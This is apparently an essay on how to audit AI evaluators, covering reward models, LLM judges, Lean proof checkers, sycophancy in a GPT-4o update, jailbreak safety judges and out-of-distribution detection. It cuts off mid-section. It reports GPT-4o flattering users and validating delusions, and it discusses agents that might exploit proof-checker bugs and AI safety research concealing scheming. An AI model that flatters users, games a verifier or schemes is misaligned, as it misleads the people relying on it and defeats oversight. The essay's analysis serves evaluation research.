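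The offline evaluations and the A/B tests therefore gave a high rating to an outcome they could not assess. OpenAI published no ratings of similar updates, so the last step of the procedure is incomplete. But the study of hypothetical conflicts found that people rate sycophantic replies higher on average, which makes it unlikely that the high rating came from bad luck with a small group of users.

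The two signals probably failed for different reasons. The offline evaluations lacked information because nobody had built one to detect sycophancy. In the A/B tests, the model's flattery could influence the people rating it. The tests also covered too short a time. A forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

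The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A test that measures whether users like the model is poorly suited to catching a fault introduced by training for their approval.

The diagnosis is different for the expert testers, who gave the update a somewhat low rating that the company overrode. Accounts differ on how low the rating was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. The New York Times article, which appeared in the Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites four employees as saying that users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely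 to return to it daily. But the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

If OpenAI's version is right, the company mainly needed a better way to measure sycophancy. If the newspaper's is right, it already had an evaluator that could assess the update, and management didn't listen. OpenAI promised fixes that cover both possibilities. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and block launches on qualitative evidence even when the A/B tests look good.

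OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that no single default can suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT every week. That is surely true of warmth or chattiness, but OpenAI had already written down what it wanted on sycophancy, so the lack of a settled standard does not seem to explain the episode.

### What to check the rating against

The diagnosis can depend on which judgement serves as the reference. If OpenAI had used its users' preferences, the update would have counted as a success.

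In experiments, the reference is often a gold model, a stronger reward model that stands in for human judgement. It can rate far more outputs than people can. But it is also a learned evaluator with a limited range, so when a case is unfamiliar to both it and the evaluator being tested, their agreement is little evidence that the rating is right.

A panel of people is slower and more expensive, but it can notice problems nobody thought to ask about, as some of OpenAI's testers did. Its members can also all make the same mistake, for instance if the system has flattered every one of them.

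A later outcome, such as whether a patient recovered or whether two friends made up, doesn't depend on how anyone felt when they gave the rating. OpenAI learned from two days of ordinary use what its launch tests had missed. But this evidence comes late, and other causes may have affected the outcome. It also exists only for things somebody allowed to happen, which makes it a bad way to find out whether a plan would cause a catastrophe.

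Mathematics has an unusual source of reference judgements in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The kernel applies the same rules to a school exercise and to an argument unlike anything in the literature, so its reliability doesn't fall as proofs become less familiar. A person or a reward model is most likely to make mistakes on those unfamiliar proofs.

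On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, 17 million lines of Lean code, with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The next day, the volunteers and developers around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code matches that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

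Proof checkers had accepted a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that mathematicians could not yet explain or follow from beginning to end. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second kernel found no errors in about 1.5 million declarations. Rubinstein was also writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright.

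A checker can still have bugs, and a determined opponent might find them. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls the worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof, but has not seen one try it unasked. The remedy was to have many independent checkers, 36 by December, including some mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem. The Riemann proof passed two of these proven checkers.

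The other limit is that a checker's verdict covers only the statement as written in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although no valid proof of it could exist.

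A valid proof can also prove something other than what a reader expects. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper.

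The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to match to the intended one because it is short and uses only definitions that experts have checked. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has also proved in Lean, is much harder to check because it depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the important ones, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it. That makes some sense, because a slip in the definitions would often make such a statement false, like the one about Fermat.

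Checking a formal proof is also different from checking the written argument it came from. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and shows that the two do not correspond. A valid Lean proof establishes its own theorem however it was produced, but it can't confirm that the written argument works if the AI that translated the argument changed it.

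### When people are the reference

Most tasks people give AI systems have no formal specification, so the reference judgement usually has to come from people. Wei Dai argues that people's judgement has a limited range too. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on unusual inputs, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such new situations, that their value judgements would be effectively random. It could also offer them temptations they can't resist. Even a well-meaning AI trying to learn what its users most want might in effect search for inputs on which their judgement fails, and it might find moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

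Dai once thought of human judgement as software with a few bugs in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning suggested instead that people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly nearly everywhere around it.

Another researcher thought the analogy was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and often know when a question is beyond them. Explicit reasoning has also worked in surroundings very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and even other humans sometimes fool people despite this check. Neither side had measured how far human judgement extends. The researcher's argument also assumes that people will take the time to reason, which someone clicking a thumbs-up rarely does.

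Telling the two failures apart is hardest where nobody can supply a better-informed verdict. One plan for making very capable AI safe is to have AI agents do the research, with each generation producing the evidence that the next is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). According to a 2026 argument, this could lead to badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent sabotages anything. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, but others require judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as how far good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour when the stakes are real. Agents that learn from reviewers' approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

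Combining the evidence is also hard to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose the papers all rely on one assumption about how such agents work, and provide no evidence if it is false. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance of scheming is about 5%, although no paper contains a mistake in its own work.

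Human research has errors too, and science usually corrects them by trying things and seeing what happens. According to the 2026 argument, this correction may come too late for a dangerous AI, because the first sign of the error could be a catastrophe. The argument is theoretical, and how often such errors would occur is unknown. Someone diagnosing the failure may therefore have a high rating but no reference judgement to compare it with. Reviewers can practise on similar questions with known answers, but somebody then has to judge whether their skill on those carries over.

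### When more than one rating is right

A human reference can mislead even on everyday cases if the question forces people to choose. Suppose 100 people have to say whether a comment is toxic, and 35 answer yes and 65 no. They might all be sure of their answers. Or 20 might be sure it is toxic and 50 sure it isn't, while the other 30 find both answers reasonable and split evenly. In the second case, half of the people consider "toxic" a reasonable answer, so a moderator who removes anything that at least half the raters could call toxic would remove the comment, but would keep it in the first case.

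Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. They prove that, under their model of how people answer, making people choose one answer reveals which answers they found reasonable only if the instructions specify what to do when several apply. They then compared eight commercial language models as judges on eleven rating tasks. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with these forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Measured against the sets of answers people would have accepted, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse than it at matching people's decisions about what to filter.

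The data sets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model the sets of answers that people would have accepted. For each task, they used a single number, the chance that someone who answered no would also have accepted yes. They tried a range of values for it, taken from the language models' behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of question can reverse a ranking of judges, but not how often it does so with real raters.

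The remedies take little work. One can add a "maybe" option and say when to use it, or ask raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. If forced choices have already been collected, one can ask both kinds of question about a small subset. In these experiments, 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit. Without one of these steps, a judge that resolves close calls differently from people may look inaccurate even if it understands the cases as well as they do.

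### Can a considered verdict be wrong?

One might object that people can't be wrong about what is good if "good" just means what they approve of after careful thought. A commenter asked Dai a version of this: how could a value system be misaligned with itself? If someone ranks two alien situations at random, it is unclear on this view what standard would make the ranking wrong.

The objection applies only to considered verdicts, which evaluators seldom collect. A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may regret it after a week's thought. If so, the rating was wrong by the user's own standard. Dai went further, answering that some values seem less arbitrary than others. A value that someone holds because a cosmic ray hit their brain has less authority than one they learned as a child or can justify philosophically. Judgements about situations far outside a person's experience may be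 more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. Dai admitted to having no definitive account of the difference.

Another commenter argued that if people can never identify the situations in which their values lead to mistakes, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, an AI that models them accurately can too. But people may be able to identify a mistake only later, or only with help, while training uses the rating they gave at the time.

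One can test for instability without first agreeing on what "good" means. The crudest test is to swap the order of two answers. A judge who always picks whichever comes first has expressed no preference between them. To test considered verdicts, one can split a panel into two groups, give them the same facts and arguments in different orders, and let them deliberate. Suppose 15 of the 20 people who hear the case for a plan first approve of it, but only 6 of the 20 who hear that case last do. If the groups come to agree after more thought, their earlier verdicts were premature and the later one is a better reference. If they never agree, there is no single considered verdict. Either group's rating then partly reflects the order of the arguments, so the panel can't assess the plan, even if its considered verdict is supposed to define what is good.

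Stability is weaker evidence, because committed believers in a conspiracy theory will give the same answer whatever order the arguments come in, and more reflection may only make them surer. Anyone who thinks a stable, considered verdict defines what is good has to accept the believers' verdict, but everyone else will want a reference judgement from outside the group.

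## Auditing the evaluator's accuracy by type of case

When an evaluator misjudges a case, testing it on twenty new cases of the same type can show whether it made an ordinary error or the case was outside its range. An audit collects such cases for each type the evaluator is likely to be given, and uses them to find its range before a failure such as a smashed vase.

The auditor first divides cases into types, using features visible before the reference judgement comes in. The auditor then draws a random sample of each type from the policy's current outputs and gets reference judgements from people who haven't seen the ratings. Finally, the auditor reports the evaluator's accuracy on each type separately, with the number of cases used to calculate each figure.

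### Which types to separate

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries, and it picked the better one 72.3% of the time. They then used software to translate the original texts, the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when they translated only the original texts, 65.7% when they translated only the summaries, and 64.4% when they translated both. An audit that sorted cases by the language of the prompt alone would have missed most of the problem. Translation may also have blurred the differences between good and bad summaries, so some of the drop may not be due to the reward model.

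An audit can also divide cases by subject matter. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI, that gives the probability that an answer is correct. When that probability was above 0.9, the answer was correct 87% to 94% of the time in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74% of the time in programming and 76% in graduate-level science. They suggest that a judge that reads code without running it can't identify which unusual input will make the code fail.

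The science figure is based on only 49 answers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The programming figure, based on 487 answers, is accurate to within about four percentage points.

### Sampling what the policy produces now

Test sets go out of date as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a reward model usually learns from outputs the policy produced before optimisation, then rates the policy as it moves further from that starting point.

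In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this reduces accuracy. They trained a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the reward model's training data, and used it to check every token the policy wrote. They called a response supported if every token in it had a probability above a threshold, 1 in 10,000 in their implementation, and unsupported otherwise.

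They paired each response with one that the original policy had written for the same prompt. They measured the reward model's accuracy against a gold model, a larger reward model that the smaller one was trained to imitate. The smaller model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses, about the same rate as on its ordinary test set. On pairs with unsupported responses, it agreed 58.10% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

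Those figures, the best known, come from the training run with the widest gap, 18 points. Two repeats gave 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%, gaps of 9 and 16 points in the same direction. For comparisons like these, the evaluator's error is the share it gets wrong. If the tolerance is one in three, supported responses fall inside the reward model's range in all three runs and unsupported responses fall outside it.

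Some of the disagreements on unsupported responses may be the gold model's own mistakes. Length may also explain part of the accuracy gap, because unsupported responses may tend to be longer. If one token in a thousand is unsupported, a response of 100 tokens has a 10% chance of containing one, and a response of 500 tokens has a 39% chance. Comparing responses of equal length would show how much of the gap remains. Dai and colleagues used the split mainly to train policies that avoid unsupported tokens, which doesn't require knowing exactly why accuracy falls.

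A change in the mix of cases can lower overall accuracy even if the evaluator stays the same. With the figures from the first run, accuracy is 74% when 10% of the responses are unsupported and 65% when 60% are. Someone who kept testing on the old set would measure about 76% throughout.

When reference judgements are easy to obtain, an audit can cover everything the policy writes. Agnihotri and Kapoor used their judge to train a small language model on mathematics problems. The judge never saw the answer key, but they used the key to check all 25,600 of the model's answers. The judge's average probability stayed four to six percentage points below the true share of correct answers. They then trained on only the problems that the model mostly failed. There the judge gave an average probability of 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct. The result on the full set, where the judge was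 slightly too cautious, would not have revealed that it was much too generous on the hard problems.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

It is easy to draw a non-random sample by accident. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own audit. One author relabelled a tenth of the cases a language-model judge had labelled, without seeing the judge's verdicts. One list was sorted by category, so the tenth covered a single category and left the judge unchecked on the rest. In another list, five of the seven real positives were among the first 22 rows, which would rarely happen by chance. The author agreed with the judge on every case in that sample, but the sample was unrepresentative.

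Rare types of case need their own samples. If a vase appears in one run in a hundred, a random sample of a thousand runs will include about ten with a vase. It is better to draw, say, a hundred runs of each type and then weight the results by how common each type is.

An audit can also group cases by rating. In the earlier example where the evaluator could not assess 1% of candidates, only about one candidate in a thousand had a rating above 4, but the winners of draws of 1,000 had an average rating of 4.8. An auditor would learn almost nothing about the winners from a random sample of candidates, so if users see only the winners, the audit should sample winners.

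Another shortcut is to label the cases on which two evaluators disagree most. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses this to rank reward models with few labels. The method is efficient for choosing between two evaluators, but it doesn't measure either one's accuracy, and it misses the cases that both get wrong in the same way.

Human reference judgements are also more reliable for some types of case than for others. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect research integrity, three people each labelled about 200 responses to each of five styles of prompt. The language-model judges agreed with people least on covert prompts, but so did people with each other. An audit should report both kinds of agreement, because otherwise a type of case that people also find hard looks like one where only the evaluator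 is weak.

Human mistakes can be corrected for in some cases. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to do it if one knows how often people err and if, given the right answer, their errors are independent of the evaluator's. Take yes-or-no verdicts, with people wrong 10% of the time whichever answer is right, and an evaluator that is right with probability a. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

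agreement = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a).

An evaluator that is right 95% of the time will agree with these people only 86% of the time, and an auditor who sees 86% can work back to 95%. But an evaluator trained on the same people's labels has probably picked up some of their mistakes. Those shared mistakes raise the agreement rate, and the correction magnifies the increase, so the auditor overestimates the evaluator's accuracy.

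To save money, auditors can have language models label every case and people check a random subset. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such a scheme with model judges that all failed on the same cases, about 8% of the total. The estimates remained valid because validity depends on the random human checks, so bad judges only increase the number of cases people have to label.

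### How many labels an audit needs

The number of labels depends on the size of the difference one wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies p and q at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly

n = 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

labelled cases of each type. For 76% and 58%, this gives 7.85 × 0.426 / 0.0324, or about 100 pairs per type. The narrower gap in Dai and colleagues' second run would take about 400. Testing many types adds to the cost, because at the 5% level about one comparison in twenty will look significant when there is no real difference. Tightening the threshold to allow for twenty comparisons roughly doubles the 100 to 200.

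Rarer errors take more cases to rule out. An evaluator that makes no mistakes in 300 cases could still have an error rate close to 1%, since an evaluator with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of doing so (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Many auditors don't fix a sample size in advance, but follow up suspicious results and stop when they are convinced. This is a serious mistake with an ordinary significance test, because an auditor who checks the result after every case and continues long enough will eventually find a "failure" in a good evaluator. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, replace the test with a series of bets. They designed the method for AI systems in general, but it works for evaluators if the auditor scores each rating as right or wrong.

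Suppose the evaluator is meant to be right at least 90% of the time on every type of case above a certain minimum size. The auditor starts with $1, picks a type, draws a random case from it and bets as if the evaluator's accuracy on that type were 70%. A wrong rating multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a right one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the evaluator meets the target on every type, the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how the auditor picks types or when the betting stops. Three wrong ratings at the start are enough to reach $20. If the evaluator's true accuracy on some type is 58%, reaching $20 usually takes about ten cases of that type.

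Searching for difficult cases is a good way to prove that an evaluator has a weakness. Finding none shows that the evaluator is sound only if the search would have found a weakness that existed. The results also don't measure the evaluator's average accuracy, because the auditor deliberately looked for difficult cases.

### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

Best-of-n needs a separate test because it compares answers to the same prompt. People usually report the correlation between ratings and reference judgements across all prompts together. That correlation can be high just because some prompts get better answers than others.

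Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A judge that gave every answer the average reference score for its prompt would therefore have a correlation of √0.81 = 0.9 with the reference scores, but it would be useless for best-of-n because it would rate all four answers to a prompt the same.

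Landesberg's actual judge, GPT-5, had an overall correlation of 0.47, which fell to 0.27 once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, and its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, partly because it gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs. Asking it directly which of two answers was better raised that share of the improvement to 61% in a test with two answers per prompt. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately.

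Easy comparisons make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't help, because it leads to the same choice.

The problem is smaller for some judges. Landesberg tested five judges on a sample of 500 prompts, and all had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, but GPT-5.2's correlation within prompts was still 0.70, and it achieved 69% of the possible improvement. Most of the answers came from different models or differently prompted ones, whereas best-of-n normally draws them all from one policy. Landesberg's test with answers from a single policy covered only 24 prompts.

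Accuracy on pairs is closer to what best-of-n requires, but as *RMGAP* (2026) points out, a single wrong comparison is enough to lose the best answer. If an evaluator is right in 76% of comparisons and its errors are independent, the best of four answers beats all three rivals only 44% of the time. (The errors are seldom independent, since all three comparisons use the same rating of the best answer, so the real figure is probably higher.)

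Some uses depend on comparing answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used reward models to pick training data from a pool of answers to many prompts. In one set of experiments, the model that was most accurate at comparing answers to the same prompt picked a worse set than a model trained to match each prompt's average rating. An audit should test the evaluator on the kind of choice it will be used to make.

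General benchmarks are still useful for drawing up a shortlist. Across 113 reward models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and its best-of-n performance, though the correlation varied by subject. The results of training are harder to predict. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that a reward model's ranking accuracy is often a poor predictor of how good a policy trained on it will be, and argues that this is partly because some ranking errors don't harm the policy.

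### An audit of safety judges

Safety researchers often use language-model judges to count successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards. These judges had agreed well with people on standard test sets. The paper *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) checked them on the kinds of output that such attempts produce.

The team took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and put them to four models using five methods of attack. People then scored 6,642 responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves, and hired labellers, who first had to pass a quiz, did the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, the two groups agreed 95% of the time on whether a response was harmful. People judged 1,437 responses harmful and 5,205 harmless.

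To compare attacks and models, the researchers used a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) did only slightly better on average. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. With one method, HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge overall.

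Accuracy also varied by category of harm and by request. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, the judges' average accuracy rose to 70%. The paper gives the earlier average as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers picked those requests for their high accuracy. Testing the judges on new responses to the same 41 requests would show how much of the gain lasts.

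A judge can have low accuracy just because its score cutoff for calling a response harmful is too high or too low. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve checks for this by plotting, at every possible cutoff, the share of harmful responses the judge catches against the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. The area under the curve is the chance that a random harmful response scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the area was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Changing the cutoff would not have helped much, because the scores contained little information about harm.

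In the audit, people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, because most of the rest were refusals or irrelevant text and labelling them would have used up the budget. The audit therefore can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, and its figures describe a selected and unusually difficult set. If 6,642 out of 100,000 responses were of this kind, and a judge was right about 55% of them and 99% of the others, its overall accuracy would be 96%. Good results on standard tests are therefore consistent with near-random results here.

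The flagged responses are still the ones that matter when researchers count successful attacks, and people considered 78% of them harmless. That figure depends on the definition of harm. The labellers counted a response as harmful if it complied with the request, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a judge with a different definition would have looked less accurate than it was.

Judges can agree and still be wrong, so checking their agreement is not a substitute for human labels. The researchers gave each response an agreement score, from 0 for an even split among the four judges to 1 for a unanimous verdict, and compared it with accuracy. On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three all got wrong. If the judges' errors were unrelated, this would match the judge's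 overall accuracy. But three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall and only 17% to 30% of the time on those responses.

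## Recognising a single case the evaluator cannot assess

An audit can show that an evaluator fails on runs with a vase only if the auditor thought to treat those runs as a type. Once in use, the evaluator will rate cases that fit none of the audited types, and somebody has to decide whether to believe each rating before any reference judgement exists. Much of the research that might help is on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

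However, an OOD case may be rated correctly or incorrectly, as with the X-rays from a hospital across town. The table uses invented numbers to show all four combinations of in-distribution or OOD cases and correct or incorrect ratings for the coffee robot's evaluator, which learned from runs with a clear counter.

| Run | Source | Rating | Reference judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear counter, good coffee | Familiar | 9 | 9 |
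| Clear counter, milk weeks past its date, which the camera doesn't show | Familiar | 9 | 2 |
| Good coffee in an orange mug, a colour absent from training | New | 9 | 9 |
| Good coffee, vase smashed on the way | New | 9 | 2 |

If old milk was as common in training as it is now, the second run is not OOD, but the evaluator still can't assess it. A perfect OOD detector would flag the orange mug but not that run. Suppose the evaluator gets 5% of 900 familiar cases and 30% of 100 new ones badly wrong. The perfect detector would flag all 100 new cases, 30 of which have badly wrong ratings, and miss the 45 badly wrong ratings among the familiar cases.

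### What the detectors compute

Most detectors give each case a score for how strange it is and flag the case if the score passes a cutoff.

One family measures distance. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns the features into a verdict. A detector can record the features of the training cases and check how far a new case lies from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

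D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

where s is the new case's list of features, μ is the average list in training, and the matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Take two features that each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, a bit like height and weight. A case at (1, 1), tall and heavy, has a distance of about 1. A case at (1, −1), tall and light, has a distance of about 4.5, although it is equally far from the average on an ordinary ruler. For a classifier with several classes, the detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

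*YRC-Bench* (2025) describes a related method, Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map the training cases into the smallest possible sphere. A case that the network maps far from the centre counts as strange.

Another family of methods uses confidence. A classifier computes a score z for each class, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities by dividing e^(z_k) for class k by the sum of e^z over all the classes. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 94%, while scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give it only 40%, so a detector might flag the second case. A reward model's confidence in a comparison is the win probability from the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives a run rated 9 a 99.9% probability of beating a run rated 2. A reward model that ignores vases would therefore assign a probability of almost 100% to good coffee with a smashed vase beating spilled coffee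 on a clear counter.

Density methods use a second model to estimate p(x), the probability of a case x under the training distribution, and flag improbable cases. Dai and colleagues ran this kind of check on every token a policy generated.

With a panel of evaluators, one can also measure disagreement, usually as the average squared gap between each member's rating and the panel's mean. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 have a disagreement of 2/3, and three ratings of 8 have none.

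### How well they find new cases

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that none of these scores measures the probability that a case came from a different source, which is what OOD detection needs. They trained an image classifier to 95% accuracy on planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They measured how well the Mahalanobis distance picked out the dogs using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher strangeness score than a random picture from the three familiar classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

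The classifier had to tell cats from planes and trucks, and the features it learned for this, perhaps fur or four legs, also fit dogs. Training didn't reward it for learning how cats and dogs differ, so the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. No distance measure can separate cases that overlap in the features it uses.

A classifier with only three classes is easy to find fault with, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. To estimate the best any detector could do with a network's features, they gave a simple linear classifier labelled examples of both familiar and new images, which a real detector never has. On a hard set of new images, even this classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 with the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data. They call the remaining error irreducible, though a more flexible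 classifier might reduce it a little. The Mahalanobis distance did worse, largely because most features had nothing to do with the difference between the two sets. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions differed for each set of new images, so someone who hasn't seen the new cases can't know which to keep.

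Confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether a classifier can assess an image. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so a classifier trained on ImageNet is rightly unsure which label to give them. It can also be very sure about an object it has never seen. When Li and colleagues set the confidence cutoff so that 95% of familiar images passed, on average more than 60% of the new ones also passed.

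Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are new and such a detector catches 40% of them. It flags 20 of these, along with about 48 familiar outputs, and misses the other 30 new outputs. A random sample of 68 outputs would contain only three or four new ones, so the flags are a much better guide than chance to where people should look. But the lack of a flag doesn't show that an output is safe.

Even with a perfect estimate of the density, a density detector may not rank cases in the best order. Suppose familiar cases follow a normal curve centred on 0 and new cases one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two sources are equally common. The points −2 and 2 are equally improbable under the familiar source, so the detector gives them the same score. Yet a case at 2 is about seven times as likely to be new as familiar, and a case at −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as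 new. The detector has an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking higher values as more likely to be new gives 0.92. Choosing the better ranking requires knowing roughly where the new cases are.

Li and colleagues argue against detecting new cases with panels or other measures of a model's uncertainty about its own parameters. They reason that this uncertainty shrinks as training data grows, and that with unlimited data from the familiar source it would vanish, even though new cases would still exist. In their experiment with planes, dogs and trucks, detection did get worse as the training set grew. But the argument only works if the data determines every parameter. Runs with a clear counter give no information about how bad it is to smash a vase, so panel members that start out rating vase-smashing differently can continue to do so however many such runs they are trained on.

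Training a detector on some strange cases helps it recognise later ones only if they are similar. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice. Another remedy is to train a classifier to be unsure about a large set of outliers. This helped the classifier catch more new classes, but lowered its accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which it should have been able to handle.

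That last drawback matters because the user of an evaluator mostly cares whether its label is right, not where the case came from. By that standard, some of the failures in the paper aren't failures. A picture with several objects is familiar, but a classifier's label for it may well be wrong, so low confidence is a useful warning. In another test, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of the examples from a different collection, SNLI, as familiar. But SNLI uses the same three labels, and if the model still labels its examples correctly, there was no need to flag them. The dogs are a failure by either standard, because every label the classifier could give them is wrong.

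Plaut and colleagues also found some direct evidence that a model's confidence predicts its errors. They gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. In models trained for chat, these probabilities did not match how often the answers were correct, but correct answers still tended to have higher probabilities, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. For example, if a model is always 90% confident when right and 80% confident when wrong, its percentages are inaccurate, but a cutoff at 85% would catch every mistake. Each question in the study had one correct answer among a few options, which is easier to be sure about than whether an essay is good.

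### When detection is possible at all

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a better detector won't always solve the problem, even when the two sources never produce the same case. Their detector learns only from familiar cases and then has to sort a mixture of familiar and new ones.

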